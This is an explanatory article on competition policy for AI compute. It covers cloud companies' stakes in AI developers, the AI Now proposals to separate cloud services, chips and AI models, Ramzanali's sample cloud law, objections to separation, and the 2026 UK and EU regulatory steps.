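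OpenAI has since loosened its ties to Microsoft. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, it can sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reported that the change allowed Amazon to offer OpenAI's models on its Bedrock service. Microsoft remains a major shareholder and OpenAI's main cloud provider. It will also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and new OpenAI products will normally reach Microsoft's Azure cloud first.

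This is partly because OpenAI had found other suppliers. Oracle and CoreWeave now provide much of its compute. According to the website index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. Anthropic also has several suppliers, including SpaceX, which rents it data-centre capacity while developing competing models.

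The stakes and contracts therefore give the cloud companies a good deal of influence over the leading developers, but less than the dominance that Vipra and Myers West feared. Microsoft gave up exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, which it probably would not have done if it could dictate terms to OpenAI. Still, when OpenAI wanted to depend less on Microsoft, it turned partly to Amazon, another of the same three cloud companies, and Amazon also took a stake in it. The fear of favouritism is more plausible for small developers, which have much less bargaining power than OpenAI.

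### Reasons for concentration beyond compute

Even a perfectly competitive cloud market might not produce a competitive market for AI models. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training a model is very expensive, while each extra answer costs very little. If training costs $100 million, a company has to recover $1 per answer if it sells 100 million answers, but only one cent per answer if it sells 10 billion.

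Vipra and Korinek describe several other advantages for large or early producers. One company can develop several related models more cheaply than separate companies could. The first companies in the market gain a lead, but must keep spending on products and marketing to hold it. Data and skilled researchers are scarce, and intellectual property rights can keep competitors out. Only some of these advantages relate to who owns the servers, so a market with few model makers does not by itself show that cloud companies have abused their power.

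They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier, and the success of cheap open-weight models has confirmed this. At the frontier they predicted one or a few producers, and there are currently three. Akimitsu finds that usage is less concentrated, with an index of about 1,150 on OpenRouter and no provider accounting for more than 19 per cent of usage there. But these figures leave out the many people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly, and they combine leading models with cheaper ones.

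AI Now argues that control of compute gives companies power over models. Vipra and Korinek are more concerned that the makers of leading models will extend their power to the products other businesses build with those models, such as software for a particular profession. OpenAI or Anthropic could do this to their own customers even if no cloud company had invested in them.

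## The proposed separations and other remedies, and how they were received

Vipra and Myers West devote the last six pages of their report to remedies. They call the main ones "potential regulatory approaches" and give most of them a single paragraph each. The report contains no draft law and does not define which companies each rule would cover, so later writers had to work out what the boldest ideas would mean in practice.

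Those ideas are structural separations, rules that bar one company from operating in two given lines of business. Vipra and Myers West propose three:

1. Separate cloud services from chip design. Developers who build their software around a chip that only one cloud company offers will find it hard to leave that company.
2. Separate AI chips from the software that programmers need to use them, or require that software to work with rival chips. The main target is Nvidia's CUDA, which makes it costly to switch to another chip designer.
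3. Separate AI model development from cloud services. A cloud company with its own models has a reason to favour them over its customers' models.

Separating cloud services from chip design could help Nvidia, because custom chips from companies like Google are some of its strongest competition. An independent company making Google's TPUs could sell to every cloud provider, but it would lose Google as a guaranteed first customer. But custom chips may also discourage new chip companies. In the FTC's *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a collection of remarks from a January event, Dave Rauchwerk, who had founded a chip company, said that founders have to tell investors their biggest potential customers may never buy, because those customers already make their own chips.

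Nvidia pays for its CUDA software out of its chip profits, so a separate CUDA company would have to find another source of income, probably by charging developers. Requiring CUDA to work with rival chips would avoid this problem, although Nvidia would then have less reason to keep improving it.

### Separation or equal treatment

Vipra and Myers West also propose a milder remedy, a nondiscrimination obligation. A cloud company could keep its AI models but would have to serve rival developers on similar terms, as common carriers such as railways must. The conflict of interest would remain, and a regulator would have to police the company's conduct.

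A little algebra shows the difference. Without regulation, refusing to serve a rival developer pays if the cloud company's share of its favoured model business's extra profit, *s* × *G*, exceeds the lost profit on rent, *M*. A nondiscrimination obligation adds a fine, *F*, and a probability, *p*, that the regulator will detect and prove the refusal. Refusing now pays only if:

*s* × *G* > *M* + *p* × *F*

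Suppose that the company owns the model business outright, that *G* is $1 billion, and that *M* is zero because chips are scarce. A $2 billion fine would deter the company only if it had at least a 50 per cent chance of getting caught. That chance may be much lower if the company merely gives the rival slower service or a longer wait for chips. Structural separation reduces *s* to zero, so the company gains nothing by refusing, even if it would never be caught.

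Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, say that nondiscrimination rules may be "second-best" because they are harder to enforce than separations. Regulators have to audit prices and service or wait for complaints, which a business may be afraid to make about a supplier it depends on. To enforce a separation, they only need to know which businesses a company owns. European regulators have found conduct hard to police. As von Thun and Hanley (2024) point out in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, Microsoft promised to offer Windows users a choice of browsers, failed to do so, and was fined €561 million in 2013.

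Even a separated cloud company could charge some customers more than others or turn some away. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore recommend nondiscrimination rules alongside separation where a company dominates its market, and Vipra and Myers West call the two remedies compatible.

### Mergers, bundling, workers and data

Vipra and Myers West want competition agencies to stop harmful mergers early, especially when large technology companies or Nvidia buy AI companies. Their example is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which supplies chip technology to many of Nvidia's rivals. The FTC feared that Nvidia would restrict those rivals' access, and that Arm would stop developing AI features that did not depend on Nvidia's hardware. The companies abandoned the merger in February 2022, after the FTC had challenged it and while British and European regulators were also investigating, although Vipra and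 Myers West write that the FTC blocked it. Merger control can do little about businesses that a company already owns, and Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq shows that a company can get much of what it wants without a formal merger.

Other proposals would regulate companies' conduct. Agencies could stop companies from bundling chips with software by default or using restrictive licences. They could also apply the rules for online marketplaces to services such as Amazon's Bedrock, so that Amazon would have to treat the developers who sell models there fairly.

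Vipra and Myers West would also ban noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival. Few people know how to get the most out of scarce AI hardware, so a new company needs to be able to hire them.

The remaining proposals concern data. As developers use up the free text on the internet, private data becomes more valuable, and cloud companies hold a great deal of it. Google could in principle train models on Gmail and Google Drive, and Amazon on data from its cloud services. Vipra and Myers West would prohibit companies from training AI on data collected from consumers for another purpose, and would limit the collection of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary.

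"Computational Power and AI" expresses caution about subsidies. Public money can strengthen the companies whose power it is supposed to reduce. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, and TSMC, already the dominant manufacturer, was among the companies that announced new American factories. A proposed national computing service for researchers would probably have had to rent capacity from the large cloud companies.

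### The case for separating cloud services from AI models

This separation has attracted the most interest of the three. Vipra and Myers West expect it to end self-preferencing, reduce the pressure to release AI systems too early, and make clear who is responsible for a model's safety.

The argument about self-preferencing is the strongest because it follows directly from the change in ownership. It is less certain how much developers would gain, since the FTC's partnerships study reported no actual case of favouritism in access to compute.

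The argument about rushed releases depends on why companies race. Vipra and Myers West think cloud companies hurry to release AI systems because an early lead in models helps them win and keep cloud customers. A company without a cloud business would not have this motive, but it would still want to release its systems before its rivals. OpenAI, which set off much of the race by releasing ChatGPT, was an AI developer with a cloud company as its investor, not a cloud company itself.

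Separation may not make responsibility clearer either. Google is plainly responsible for Gemini, since it builds the model and runs the servers. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains a model, another hosts it and a third builds a product on it, and separation would make such arrangements more common. A law could instead name the party responsible for each safety decision, regardless of who owns the servers.

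### A sample law and three hard cases

The most detailed version of the idea is in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It cites *Computational Power and AI* among earlier calls for separation and includes sample legislation for Congress. Starting a year after passage, the law would bar companies that sell basic cloud services, such as servers and storage, from owning businesses that develop, sell or use AI models, as well as AI application businesses and finished online software businesses. The cloud company and the separated businesses could not share directors or staff. Federal and state officials would enforce the law, and injured companies could sue for three times their losses.

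This is much broader than closing a cloud company's AI laboratory. Amazon's other businesses, including its Alexa voice assistant, also use AI models, so Amazon would have to part with its whole cloud division. The ban on selling models would apparently stop that division from running Bedrock, even if it offered only other companies' models. The law has no minimum company size, so it would also apply to small cloud companies. It would also affect Nvidia, which rents out computing power together with ready-made models.

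Google is the hardest case for any separation because it designs chips, runs a cloud business and builds Gemini. Under Ramzanali's sample law, Google's parent, Alphabet, could keep Gemini but would have to give up Google Cloud. The chip business could go with either. Vipra and Myers West's proposals would also separate the chip business from the cloud business, but would not clearly stop Gemini's owner from keeping the chip business.

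Ramzanali's law would not cover private clouds, the computers a company runs only for itself. Alphabet could therefore keep the data centres it uses for Gemini and its search engine. Other developers could rent from a Google Cloud that had no models of its own to favour, but Alphabet would still have far more computing power for Gemini than most of them could afford.

The second difficulty is how to treat minority stakes. Vipra and Myers West don't specify how large a stake would count as owning a developer. Ramzanali sets the main limit at 25 per cent of a company's shares, profits, assets or board seats. According to the blueprint, Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, which is under the limit. But the proposed law would also ban a smaller stake if it came with sensitive business information or influence over strategy. That would probably rule out a stake held by a cloud company that received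 weekly figures on its partner's revenue, as one did in the FTC's study.

A purely passive 14 per cent stake would be legal but would still give the cloud company some reason to favour its partner. The company would profit from refusing to serve a rival if the partner gained more than about seven times the profit lost by not renting to that rival, which is easily possible in a shortage. A contract for a share of revenue could have the same effect, and the 25 per cent test wouldn't cover it because the test counts only profits. Ramzanali's nondiscrimination rules would partly close this gap by stopping a cloud company from giving scarce capacity first to any developer it had invested in or formed a partnership with.

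Some developers build their own data centres. Meta could keep doing so, because its data centres would count as a private cloud. Ramzanali accepts that this exemption leaves some vertical integration in place, but argues that companies of all sizes run their own computers and that a ban would be hard to administer. A company with no cloud customers also has nobody to discriminate against. But under the sample law, SpaceX would probably have to stop either renting capacity to Anthropic or developing its own models. The exemption could therefore lead companies in this position to leave spare chips idle instead of renting them to rivals.

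### Objections

One objection to separation is that a company can build better and cheaper AI if it designs the chips, data centres and models together. As a compromise, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest in a footnote that regulators could let chips and cloud services stay together but separate both from AI models. This would preserve some of the efficiency, but not the direct link between Google's chip designers and the Gemini team.

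Separate companies can also work closely together. Nvidia and TSMC have been partners since 1998, and Anthropic uses Google's chips without belonging to Google. Microsoft designed one of its AI chips with OpenAI, according to Ramzanali. These examples suggest contracts can replace much of what common ownership provides, although Google and Microsoft both had a financial stake in the developer they worked with.

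Another objection is that AI developers would lose their main investors. Microsoft and Amazon have put billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic, although much of that money came back to them as payment for cloud services. A separated cloud company could still buy a small passive stake, but it would probably pay less for a stake that gave it no information or influence.

Ramzanali's blueprint would make the problem worse for small developers, because its nondiscrimination rules also ban free cloud credits and volume discounts. Credits can tie a start-up to one provider, but they are one of the few ways it can get computing power before it has revenue. Ramzanali argues that a break-up might benefit the parent companies' shareholders, since an independent cloud company could win customers who don't want to buy from a competitor, but that benefit does not help a developer looking for billions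 of dollars to train its next model.

The third objection is that separation could make AI less safe. If new companies could compete more easily, they might all take more risks to get ahead. This possibility follows from Vipra and Korinek's point about concentration and safety. Vipra and Myers West predict the opposite, because they expect separation to remove the cloud companies' motive to rush.

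Both effects could occur. At first, separation would hardly change the number of leading developers, since Google's model business would still exist but have a different relationship with its cloud business. Any reduction in racing would therefore come early, and the added pressure would follow only if new companies reached the frontier. Nobody has measured either effect, and it would be unwise to support or oppose separation mainly on safety grounds.

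### Who took up the ideas

Several other groups made similar proposals after September 2023. Narechania and Sitaraman would treat cloud computing like electricity, a basic service open to everyone. At the FTC event in January 2024, Sitaraman, speaking for himself and not the agency, called separation "a very clean and administrable way" to prevent self-preferencing. von Thun and Hanley, writing for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, suggested that regulators force the largest technology companies to sell their cloud businesses. They went further than AI Now by suggesting that AI models be separated from operating systems. They cite AI Now's report for its account of CUDA rather than for its proposals.

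The idea of separation predates the report. A 1906 US law barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, and in 2021 members of Congress proposed a similar rule for large online platforms. The recent proposals come from people who know one another. Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt group that published Ramzanali's blueprint, Ramzanali thanks Myers West for comments, and the AI Now report thanks von Thun for a point about chip subsidies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

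*Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) uses the report to support a more moderate programme. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was responding to a manifesto in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to distribute superintelligence widely. Goodman argues that the promise means little while a few companies control compute. The article recommends the AI Now report for its ideas on nondiscrimination and common carriage, but does not mention its proposals for separation. Goodman also suggests that companies building data centres could set aside some computing power for charities, local governments and schools.

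Sceptics such as Albrecht and Manne and Copenhagen Economics have mostly addressed cloud regulation in general.

### What governments have done

No separation of cloud services from AI models had taken effect by late 2026, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft each still had a cloud business and an AI laboratory. Congress did not pass the 2021 platform bill, which would probably have covered all three. Von Thun and Hanley explain that European law makes a break-up difficult because regulators should prefer a change in conduct that is equally effective and no more burdensome for the company.

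The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market and concluded that competition was not working well. It recommended further investigations of Amazon and Microsoft, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. These could lead the CMA to give them "strategic market status", which allows it to impose rules on how a company behaves. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft this status for its business software but not its cloud service. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make a final decision. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* reports that the possible measures concern how Microsoft bundles its software and how easily other developers can connect their products to it.

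In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on dominant online platforms. Neither service met the law's usual numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on their lasting dominance and the cost of switching. It also found that AI tools had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud provider, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*. In early October the Commission planned to finalize the decision in November, according to Dobler's (2026) *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären*. The companies would then have six months to comply.

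The likely duties include unbundling services and making them work with competitors' services, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. These duties resemble AI Now's proposals on bundling and interoperability, but under them Amazon and Microsoft could keep their AI businesses. The provisional finding does not cover Google Cloud, although Google is the only one of the three companies with a leading AI model of its own.
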